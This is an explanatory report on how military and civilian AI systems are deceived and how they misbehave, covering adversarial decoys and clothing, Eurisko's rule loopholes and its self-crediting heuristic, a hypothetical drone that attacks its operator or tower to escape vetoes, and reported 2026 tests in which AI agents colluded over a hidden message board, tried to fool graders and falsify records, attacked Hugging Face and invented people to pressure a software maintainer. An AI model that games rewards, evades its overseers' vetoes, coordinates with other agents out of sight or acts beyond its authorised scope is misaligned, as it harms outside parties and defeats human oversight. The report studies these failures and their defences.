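In 2019, DARPA launched a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). As an example of the threat, it cited an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit (DARPA, 2019). Existing defences mostly worked against one known attack each, and GARD was meant to find defences that worked against whole categories of attack.

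As the programme was winding down, Matt Turek, a deputy director at the agency, said it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and handed some of them to the Pentagon's AI office. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), he warned that the right sticker might make software mistake a tank for a school bus. His quoted remarks contain no figures for how often the defences worked. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in the 2024 fiscal year and requested nothing in 2025.

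The programme's clearest legacy is a set of public testing tools. DARPA's *GARD* lists Armory, a virtual testbed for running many attacks against a defence under repeatable conditions, and APRICOT, a dataset for studying printed patches in real scenes. It also lists a software library of attacks and defences, which DARPA (2021) says began outside the programme, and a collection of "test dummies" from Google that represent common ideas about defence. These tools help developers discover that a defence fails, but they aren't a general solution, and later results suggest that nobody has one. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried eight published defences against their own attack, and the attack still succeeded at least 70% of the time.

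DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), starts from the premise that little is known about such attacks outside the laboratory. According to DARPA's *SABER*, they "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and the risks to fielded systems remain largely unknown. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that earlier researchers mostly had complete control over the data and access to the system's inner workings.

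SABER funds a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles first and drones afterwards. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the trained model, although an enemy can also attack the sensors, the data links or the surroundings. In February 2026, DARPA awarded BAE Systems, a large arms manufacturer, $3.9 million for part of the work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). No results from SABER appear to be public yet.

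### What a decoy has to cost

In Ukraine, both armies deceive each other with much simpler objects. Since 2024 Russia has sent unarmed foam Gerbera and wooden Parodiya drones alongside armed ones in its attacks. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly and makes the drone look like an armed Shahed. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, puts the price of each below $10,000 and cites media reports that they made up half of the drones in these attacks. The article's writer served in a command post at Pokrovsk and later founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, and so has an interest in making them look worthwhile.

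In financial terms alone, a decoy pays for itself when the enemy spends at least as much to destroy it as it cost. The table divides the price of each decoy by the price of the weapon used to destroy it. Most of the prices come from the War on the Rocks article, which gives a range of several hundred thousand to several million dollars for Western interceptor missiles. The table assumes $500,000. The last row compares a $30,000 replica of a Patriot air-defence battery with a Russian missile assumed to cost $2 million. The replica's price comes from Adevărul's *De la șabloane militare la tactici de supraviețuire*, a Romanian summary of a New York Times report from July 2026.

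| Decoy | Weapon spent on it | Weapons each decoy must attract to repay its price |
|---|---|---|
| Foam or wooden drone, $10,000 | Western interceptor missile, $500,000 | 0.02 |
| Foam or wooden drone, $10,000 | Sting interceptor drone, $2,500 | 4 |
| Inflatable vehicle, $10,000 | Javelin missile, $216,717 | 0.05 |
| Inflatable vehicle, $10,000 | First-person-view attack drone, $400 | 25 |
| Patriot replica, $30,000 | Russian missile, $2 million | 0.015 |

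Against expensive missiles, decoys are worth their cost even if nine out of ten fail to attract one. Against cheap drones they lose money, because a flying decoy rarely uses up four interceptors and an inflatable tank seldom survives 25 hits. The $400 price for an attack drone leaves out its explosive and any special sensor, so the real cost ratio is somewhat better for the decoy. The writer concludes that a ground decoy meant to use up such drones would have to cost a fraction of $400, and knows of no documented case of anyone fielding one that cheap.

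A decoy's value depends on what it protects as well as on the price of the weapon it draws. A complete Patriot battery costs about $1 billion, according to Adevărul, so a $30,000 replica that diverts one missile from a real battery is worth far more than its price. A decoy can also gain time, or draw fire away from a road that troops need for an hour.

### Who or what the decoys deceived

Destroying a decoy doesn't prove that the defender mistook it for the real thing. Suppose half the approaching drones are armed, an armed one would do $2 million of damage, and an interceptor costs $500,000. An unidentified drone threatens $1 million of damage on average, so it makes sense to shoot at it even if the crew knows there's an even chance it's a foam decoy. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) distinguishes deception that increases ambiguity from deception that makes a wrong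 conclusion more attractive, and Russia's decoy drones can succeed through ambiguity alone.

There is good evidence that people have been deceived in this war. On the night of 5 January 2025, the War on the Rocks writer made a fake radio call from the Pokrovsk command post, pretending to be in a nearby trench and asking for help. The Ukrainians knew that the Russians were listening, but not who held the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an apparent prisoner coming out of a bunker there to search the trench. Ryan and Singer write that before an attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recordings of Ukrainian voices. Ukraine's Third Army Corps says that a special unit used fake signals and stories when the corps retook the settlement of Nove in September 2026. Its commander called deception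 a key factor, though he had an obvious reason to credit his own staff.

Evidence about machines is much weaker. The War on the Rocks article proposes aiming decoys at the whole automated chain that senses and classifies targets, but the writer calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result" and notes that outsiders cannot observe what a classifier decided. The writer is an entrepreneur who sells decoys and would benefit from claiming more, which makes the admission more believable. The writer also expects any advantage to be brief, because the enemy can retrain the classifier on decoys it has identified.

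The Patriot crews are a more relevant example. According to Adevărul, they switched their batteries from automatic to manual control so that the computer wouldn't launch very expensive missiles at slow or cheap targets such as drones. This shows that the crews didn't trust the automatic mode with their scarce missiles. But a computer that fires at an armed drone has correctly identified a real threat. Using too expensive a missile on it is a fault in the computer's priorities, not deception.

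A video of an attack drone hitting an inflatable tank would be weak evidence that the decoy fooled recognition software. A pilot usually picks the target in Ukraine, so the hit mainly shows that the pilot was wrong. Better evidence would be a record from the drone's computer showing that the software gave the decoy a high score before any person selected it. Both armies recover enough wreckage to have such records, but neither has much reason to publish them.

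### A second sensor, or a person who looks

People are easy to deceive too, and an armed force needn't rely on one camera. A thermal camera can expose a painted plywood tank because the decoy has no warm engine. The kinds of deception a second sensor protects against depend on how the software combines data from the two.

Suppose that each of two sensors misses 10% of real tanks and accepts 30% of decoys, and that their mistakes are independent.

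| Rule | Real tanks missed | Decoys accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 10% | 30% |
| Report a tank if either sensor finds one | 1% | 51% |
| Report a tank only if both sensors find one | 19% | 9% |

The first way of combining sensors is good at finding hidden tanks but worse than a single sensor at rejecting decoys. Requiring the sensors to agree rejects most decoys but misses more real tanks. An enemy who mixes camouflaged tanks with decoys can exploit either rule, so the right choice depends on whether missing a tank or attacking a decoy would be worse.

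The assumption that the sensors err independently is the weaker part of the calculation. Three independent sensors that each accept 30% of decoys would all accept the same decoy only 2.7% of the time. But if the enemy can afford to give one decoy in ten the right shape, heat and radar reflection, at least 10% will pass however many such sensors the defender adds.

Zhu and colleagues demonstrated a shared failure of this kind with clothing. A pattern made for an ordinary camera doesn't show up in a thermal one, and vice versa, so people have assumed that combining the two is safer. The team printed a calculated pattern on a shirt and trousers and covered chosen 25-millimetre squares with aluminium film, which changes how the body's heat appears to a thermal camera. Five volunteers wore these clothes and the comparison outfits indoors and outdoors, at distances of 2 to 15 metres. Detectors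 that used visible light, heat or both missed people in the adversarial clothing 71% of the time on average, compared with 9% to 20% for ordinary clothes.

A random pattern of the same materials did no better than ordinary clothes, so the effect depended on the calculated design. The team had full access to the detectors, and 15 metres is still very close for a battlefield. In simulation, though, one pattern optimised against several detectors also fooled detectors left out of the optimisation between 76% and 99% of the time. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) therefore argues that testers should measure robustness on combined sensors instead of one at a time. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) similarly tells applicants that the red team must consider effects on several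 sensors.

A person would probably catch many of the attacks that defeat these detectors. A guard would easily notice someone in a shirt covered with coloured squares and metal film, or people giggling inside a box. But as with KataGo's rings, the guard has to look at the scene itself and not just at the software's output. A well-made inflatable tank, though, may fool both the guard and the software because it looks like a tank.

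Military planners also prepare for the enemy to check what it sees. Ryan and Singer explain that American doctrine normally treats the enemy's sensors as a channel for reaching the commander, the real target. NATO's principles require a deception to be verifiable by the enemy's own intelligence collection and to build on what the enemy already believes. If a staff expects an attack from the north, a decoy there can pass the camera, the thermal sensor and the analyst, because the deceiver built it to fool the sensors and the analyst already expected it. The most useful check comes from a source that the deceiver didn't know about or lacked the resources to imitate, such as an agent on the ground or a record of where the vehicles were last week.

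Checking can also be dangerous. The Russian soldiers at Pokrovsk acted as a careful force should when they went out to verify the call for help, but this let the Ukrainians watching by drone see who held the trench.

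## Eurisko's winning fleets and the drone simulation that never took place

Decoys and printed patterns make a system fail, but a system can also succeed in a way that the people who wrote its rules never considered. A well-documented early case is Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University. In 1981 and 1982, it designed the fleets that won the American championship of Trillion Credit Squadron, a spaceship combat game in the Traveller series.

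Each player spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet before the tournament. According to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), the battles took little tactical skill, so the outcome depended mostly on the designs. The rules ran to more than 100 pages. A fleet could have up to 100 ships, and the player had to choose about 50 features for each ship, such as armour, fuel and weapons. With ten choices for each feature, a single ship would have 10⁵⁰ possible designs, far too many to try one by one.

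### How Eurisko searched

Eurisko used *heuristics*, explicit rules of thumb that it could test, rewrite and add to, rather than a neural network. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and gave the program a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each fairly fast, moderately armoured and built around one huge gun. This choice looked sound because the game's designers had run their own computer model and concluded that about twenty large ships was best, and most human players used similar fleets.

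The program then changed the fleet, randomly at first, and ran simulated battles between the versions. After each battle it listed the differences between winner and loser and proposed several rules that would have favoured the winner, such as "more armour is better". It checked these rules against its records of earlier battles. If several passed, it built new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and ran battles between those fleets. The rules that passed these tests guided the next round of changes. When fleets beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, Eurisko kept the rules involved but rated them lower, and tried a very different design next.

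Eurisko also rated game concepts on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Its rating for energy guns fell from 500 to 100 after many battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to them.

In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, Johnson (1984) puts the number of battles at about 10,000. Lenat reports 1,300 hours of computing and battles lasting 2 to 30 minutes. The two accounts are consistent if the average battle took just under eight minutes.

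### Ninety-six ships against twenty

The 1981 fleet had 96 ships. Most of them were slow and heavily armoured and carried many small missile weapons in place of one big gun. Lenat gives the typical course of a tournament battle:

| | Eurisko's ships | Opponent's ships |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 96 | 20 |
| After one exchange of fire | 81 | 15 |
| After two | 70 | 11 |
| After four | 46 | 1 |

In the first exchange, Eurisko lost three times as many ships as it sank, but it lost only 16% of its fleet while the opponent lost 25%. The opponent's fire therefore weakened faster, and the gap widened with each exchange. Eurisko defeated the opponent in the fifth.

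The fleet also included one tiny, unarmed ship so agile that no normal enemy could hit it. Eurisko came across the idea when a lifeboat, the only ship left in a losing fleet, survived round after round. It then designed a clumsy specialist ship to destroy such lifeboats in case an opponent brought one, but none did.

Lenat had never played the game before the tournament. His second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing, and later opponents gave up after an exchange or two. In the final, his opponent surrendered after Lenat pointed out that if he were losing, he could leave only the unhittable ship in the front line, withdraw the rest for repairs, and restart the battle as often as he liked.

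The organisers changed the rules for 1982. Among other things, they banned repairs during battle, which made the unhittable ship nearly worthless. Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament, which would have been too little time for the program in its first year. But by then Eurisko had general heuristics to start from. One recommended going close to an extreme in almost every design choice, but not all the way. The new fleet consisted mostly of very fast ships with no armour, and it won. According to Lenat, the organisers then told him that they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won again, so he stopped entering.

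Lenat read the results after every 12 hours or so of computing, deleted heuristics he thought wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for winning and Eurisko 40%, and said neither could have won alone. He credits the program with all the innovative designs, and himself with recognizing the importance of some of them and removing errors that would have wasted a great deal of time. A commenter on *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that it was Lenat who won, using Eurisko to run tedious simulations, but admits to knowing nothing about the game. Lenat doesn't describe a run without his daily intervention, which would have been the best evidence of how much the program contributed. He does mention that the runner-up in 1981 had a similar, less extreme fleet, so other players could also find the basic idea.

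### Good tactics or gaps in the rules

Lenat himself concluded that Eurisko had found "unrealistic loopholes" and that little of what it found would apply to real naval design. His clearest example was the game's rule that a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew.

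One can tell a tactic from a loophole by tracing the advantage to the rule that produces it and asking whether anything outside the game works that way. Casualties in a real battle are not rounded down to a power of ten, and a real enemy would not wait while a damaged fleet withdrew for repairs behind one small boat. The advantage of small, agile ships is less clear-cut, since small, fast targets really are harder to hit. Using many cheap ships is more clearly a real tactic, because a fleet that loses a smaller share of its strength in each exchange has an advantage under almost any rules. But how many cheap ships equal one expensive one depended entirely on the game's prices and damage tables.

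A second test is to change the suspect rule and see whether the advantage survives. The organisers roughly did this between the two tournaments. Johnson says the 1981 fleet reflected a judgement that defence mattered more than offence, but the 1982 fleet had almost no defence except speed. A sound principle of naval warfare shouldn't reverse when the rules of a game change. The preference for small weapons held up better, since Eurisko kept it even after the new rules made large weapons much cheaper. The comparison is crude because the organisers changed several rules at once, and Lenat doesn't explain which change made armour a bad purchase. An air force could run the same test more carefully on Falco's head-on gun attack by changing only the simulated gun.

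Lenat wanted to win a tournament, so he considered the loopholes a success. He thought Eurisko's lack of common sense had helped, because human designers carried over ideas from real life and built the kind of fleets that the game's creators expected. A ship whose survival depended on a crew of 101 would have been less useful to the Office of Naval Research, which helped pay for the project.

Eurisko also produced an unwanted case of specification gaming. One new heuristic quickly reached a rating of 999. Lenat found that whenever a valuable conjecture appeared, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers and so received part of the credit. Eurisko kept whatever scored well, so this behavior could arise without any notion of cheating. It was difficult to stop because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually moved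 a small part of the code to where the rest of the program could not modify it.

### The drone that turned on its operator

The best-known story of a military AI doing something similar is fictional. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air combat, held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. According to the society's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, he warned that AI is easy to deceive and finds very unexpected strategies. As an example, he described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator made the final decision and sometimes refused permission. "It killed the operator," Hamilton said. He added that when "we" trained it to lose points for that, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used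 to reach it.

The story spread quickly. *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator* (Tuquero, 2023) reports that the Society added a correction to its report on 2 June. Hamilton now said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never tested an armed AI in this way, real or simulated, but he still considered the outcome plausible. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek denied that the service had run any such simulation, according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). Navy Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) quotes her calling it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation".

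There is no evidence that the Air Force or anyone else ever ran this simulation. Hamilton's first version was oddly specific for a hypothetical, and The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”* pointed out that a headquarters spokesperson might not know about an obscure test at one base. But Hamilton, the only witness, withdrew his account, and none of the reports gives a date, a simulator or the name of anyone else who was there. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) could not identify who outside the military had come up with the thought experiment.

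Experts disagreed about how far-fetched the story was. In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023), Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, said he didn't think it could have happened as described and that the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons would have caught anything like it. That is a reason to doubt that such a drone would enter service, but not that one could misbehave in a simulation, and simulations are run partly to find such problems. Scharre was also sceptical, because learning agents rarely reach a higher understanding and turn on their controllers. More often, he said, they take instructions literally or exploit their reward, like a Tetris program that paused the game just before it would have lost.

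### An illustration with three vetoes

The drone in Hamilton's story can go wrong in this literal way without "realising" anything. In an invented example, a drone finds ten targets worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes three. The designers first award points only for destroyed targets, then add a 50-point penalty for harming the operator.

| What the drone does | Points with no penalty | Points with the penalty |
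|---|---|---|
| Obeys all three vetoes | 70 | 70 |
| Harms the operator, then hits all ten | 100 | 50 |
| Destroys the tower, then hits all ten | 100 | 100 |

The penalty makes harming the operator worse than obeying, but the drone can still gain the extra 30 points by escaping the vetoes in some other way. If the designers also penalise attacks on the tower, the drone can fly behind a hill where the signal doesn't reach, or fire before the operator has time to answer. Each of these earns 100 points until the designers penalise it too. They have to anticipate every such route, because the drone needs to find only one they missed during training.

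Even with a penalty for harming the operator, the drone may score higher by doing so. If the operator vetoes six targets, obeying earns 40 points, while harming the operator earns 100 − 50 = 50. A fixed penalty works only if it is larger than the total points the drone could gain by escaping the vetoes.

The Traveller organisers faced a real version of this problem when they banned what had made the 1981 fleet so strong and Eurisko won with something else. KataGo's attackers likewise found the ring attack after the team had closed the passing loophole. Both cases show that banning one winning method can leave another open, though neither involved harming anybody.

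The illustration depends on vetoes reducing the drone's reward, and often they wouldn't. A drone with only seven missiles can use them all on the seven permitted targets and earn 70 points, whereas firing one at the operator leaves six missiles and a maximum of 60 points. With ten missiles, the drone has an incentive to attack the operator, because the remaining nine can earn 90 points, compared with 70 from the permitted targets alone.

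The drone must also be able to discover that hitting the operator ends the vetoes. In reinforcement learning, the simulator has to represent the operator as something the drone can hit, and has to stop the vetoes afterwards. Many developers simulating an attack on missile sites would have no reason to include either feature. If both are included, and the drone's early, nearly random flights hit the operator once in 1,000 attempts, 100,000 training flights would contain about 100 examples. That could be enough to reinforce the behavior. A system that plans with general knowledge of how communications work might not need such accidents, and software agents did exceed their tasks in cyber tests in 2026.

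Finally, destroying the tower helps the drone only if silence counts as permission. The War Zone asked why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could have made it impossible, for instance by setting areas where the drone can't fire. They could also lock the weapon until it receives the operator's coded approval for each target. Destroying the tower would then earn nothing, because no approvals would arrive. With a lock, the designers wouldn't have to list every way to silence the operator, but they would have to keep the lock out of the policy's reach, like the code that Lenat protected from Eurisko's heuristics.

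The lock also shifts the drone's incentive towards influencing the operator. The drone can still earn 100 points if the operator approves all ten targets, so training would favour anything that makes the three doubtful ones look legitimate, such as reporting them from the angle at which they most resemble missile launchers. The operator would still make the decision, but on evidence the drone had selected.

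## Cyber agents that attacked outside their tests in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, left the test they were taking and attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. Developers use Hugging Face's website to share AI models and datasets.

Each agent was a *large language model*, a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text and then, through reinforcement learning, from practice on many kinds of task. The dogfighting agent Falco could only fly and shoot, but a language-model agent can attempt almost anything a person could do from a keyboard. It reads its instructions, writes out its reasoning, sends a command to a computer, reads the result and continues, sometimes for days.

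### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent is told about a known software flaw and must build a working attack that exploits it. The agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data from the target system. According to its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI switched off the *classifiers*, separate programs that block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the models' full ability. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic review of risky commands that OpenAI uses in its products. A *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, was supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

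Many of the tasks probably had no solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

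On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages in a shared store of software packages, where other agents could find them. According to METR, about 1,200 agents had used this message board by 13 July, leaving more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. OpenAI says they ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its classifiers off.

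Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board. But of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. The impossible tasks were a major reason these agents went to the board. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there.

### What the agents were after

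OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to find the test's answers, while METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The difference matters because, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task.

About 700 agents attacked a company partly because they were wrong about how they would be scored. They had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would check how they had obtained their flags and fail any agent that couldn't show a legitimate attack. So instead of simply submitting the flags, they looked for ways to fool the grader, and hoped to learn how it worked from records of other ExploitGym runs stored on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted theirs and passed.

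METR's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why agents kept going after they had their flags. It draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. But the investigators couldn't read that much text, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. METR warns that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry and could remove confidential material, though METR says that unmarked cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions. Hugging Face's investigators reached a compatible view of the motive. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

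At least 20% of the agents in METR's sample showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small experiments. In the cases METR examined, the aim was to fool the automatic grader, not human investigators. An acceptance test that uses a similar grader could pass an agent that had learned to satisfy the grader without doing the task.

OpenAI traces some of this behaviour to training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. This was ordinary specification gaming, and OpenAI found that such cheating became more common during the training that produced the research model. The agents still had this tendency when they were run on ExploitGym.

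A simple desire for reward doesn't explain all of the agents' behavior. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn about the grader. Many of them already expected the grader to disqualify them and had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and thinks the habit spread to channels it hadn't provided.

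### Two measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests later in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents access to the live internet so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

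In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The agents didn't break out of their sandbox, since AISI had opened the connection they used.

By these figures, Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. This is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity. Some prompts also contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. These mistakes can't be the whole cause, because agents also went outside the limits in some runs where they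 had what they needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but didn't say how they could use the open internet.

AISI then tested this in a full simulation, where an agent could attack an apparent outsider without reaching anyone real. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, completed such an attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

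These percentages count completed attacks, so they depend on both a model's willingness to attack and its skill. Astra is more skilled. In December, AISI reported that Astra had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap in supply-chain attacks, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models.

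OpenAI claims in its safety documentation that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. This claim and AISI's result could both be true. A model may overstep less often in ordinary programming and office work, but more often in a difficult hacking task of the kind that had already caused trouble. AISI's result is also uncertain because Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently.

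### Compared with the drone

The people running the tests did not anticipate these strategies. AISI had expected its agents to use the internet to download tools, not to deceive strangers. OpenAI had less excuse for being surprised, because its agents had been leaving each other notes in the package store since May. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, and staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity made the store unavailable. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents four days later.

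In the drone story, the machine removed a human who was preventing it from earning points. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faced tasks they couldn't complete and misunderstood the grader, but no human was refusing them permission.

The agents also found their strategy differently from a drone trained by trial and error, which could learn to attack its operator only if the simulator included one. OpenAI had not built Hugging Face into its test, but the agents used their general knowledge of how AI developers store data to infer that useful records might be there. Leaving a target out of the training environment therefore offers little protection against a system that can reason about the world beyond that environment.

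METR found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the others. Astra's behaviour is more relevant to the operator's veto. It often asked for permission before attacking, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Keeping a weapon locked until someone approves the target would make it no safer if the approval came from a program like that.

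All of these were civilian models in tests of hacking ability. None controlled a weapon or defended a military network, and AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. A dogfighting agent that can only move a control stick, or a recogniser that can only label an image, could not do anything comparable. The results are relevant to armed forces that give language models access to computers and networks, but they don't measure how often such systems would fail.

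The missing safeguards also matter. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, restoring the software and standing instructions used in its products reduced attacks on out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. However, this result comes from the company whose product was at fault, and Astra's response to stricter wording shows that instructions don't always suffice. A military unit that wanted an agent for offensive hacking would have to switch off at least some of the classifiers, because they block that work. But it could keep the instructions, the review of risky commands and the barriers around the network.

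### Could a defensive agent pose as the Red Cross?

*Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) argues that even defensive agents, which only protect their own side's computers, could break the law of armed conflict without anyone ordering it. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law, and Adriaan Wiese, who runs a defence-technology company, wrote the post for the Lieber Institute, part of the US military academy at West Point.

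They expect the shortage of human cyber defenders to lead armed forces to hand more decisions to autonomous agents. Developers may train such an agent by reinforcement learning to minimise successful attacks and let it find the best means. It could learn from past data that attackers tend to spare systems belonging to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), or read online that the ICRC's status protects it. Defensive agents also commonly have tools for creating decoys, including fake systems that appear to belong to someone else. The agent will disguise a military network as the ICRC's if doing so would reduce attacks by a law-abiding enemy.

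Suppose that 20 attacks succeed each month and the agent loses a point for each. If 40% of the successful attackers would have left an apparent ICRC system alone, the disguise saves the agent eight points a month. It doesn't help against attackers who ignore the emblem, so the agent has the strongest incentive to use it against an enemy that respects the law. Such an enemy has less reason to keep respecting the emblem once it discovers the trick.

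The law depends on whom the agent imitates. The relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and Kwik and Wiese read them as follows:

| The military network poses as | Position if the agent only defends |
|---|---|
| The ICRC or another body with a protected emblem | Forbidden under Article 38 |
| A civilian network | Apparently allowed, because Article 37 mainly forbids feigning civilian status in order to kill, injure or capture |
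| An enemy network | Disputed: one reading forbids it only in support of an attack, while a broader one also forbids using it to shield military operations |

The ban on misusing the emblem is absolute, so it applies even if the operators neither intended nor foresaw the disguise, even if the disguise fools nobody, and whether the attacker is a person or another AI agent. A red cross displayed on a website clearly counts as an emblem, but lawyers disagree about whether domain names, network addresses and other data that identify a system's owner also count.

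The argument is weakest on whether an agent would actually do this, because the post cites no recorded case. It does describe agents that use decoys creatively without being programmed to, which supports the claim that they could produce such a disguise. Whether they would choose this one depends on their training. An agent gets no reward for displaying the emblem if the simulated attackers ignore it, as they probably would unless someone had programmed them to respect it.

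A language-model agent could get the idea from reading instead. It would also read that the practice is forbidden, but that might not stop it, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face went ahead after recognising that their conduct was out of bounds. In AISI's incident, eight months after the post, an agent invented false identities without any instruction to deceive, though these were fictitious software developers and the agent was attacking, not defending. Researchers could test the idea directly and fairly cheaply by giving a defensive agent a free choice of decoys in a simulation where some attackers spare protected organisations, then counting how often it borrows a protected identity.

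Kwik and Wiese propose that human trainers teach the agent which names, signs and addresses it must never imitate. A list of forbidden identities can be incomplete, so it would be safer to let the agent use only decoys that a lawyer has approved, though this would make the agent somewhat less inventive. Kwik and Wiese also want protected organisations to adopt digital emblems that attackers can verify. The ICRC has developed one, and participants tried it at a NATO cyber centre's exercise. If the ICRC used it on all its systems and attackers checked for it, an agent could no longer protect a military network by displaying a copied ICRC logo.

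## Decision-support systems in crisis games and target selection

The agents that attacked Hugging Face issued their own commands. Armed forces more often use language models in a *decision-support system*, software that gives a human commander assessments, targets or options but doesn't act on them. The commander can reject a bad suggestion only if they notice that it is bad.

### Language models as heads of state

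Real military advice is mostly secret, so researchers have used simulated crises to study how language models might advise. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had a single model control all eight imaginary countries in each game, which lasted 14 turns of one day each. Every turn, the model chose each country's actions from a list of 27, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. Some games began peacefully, others with an invasion or a cyberattack.

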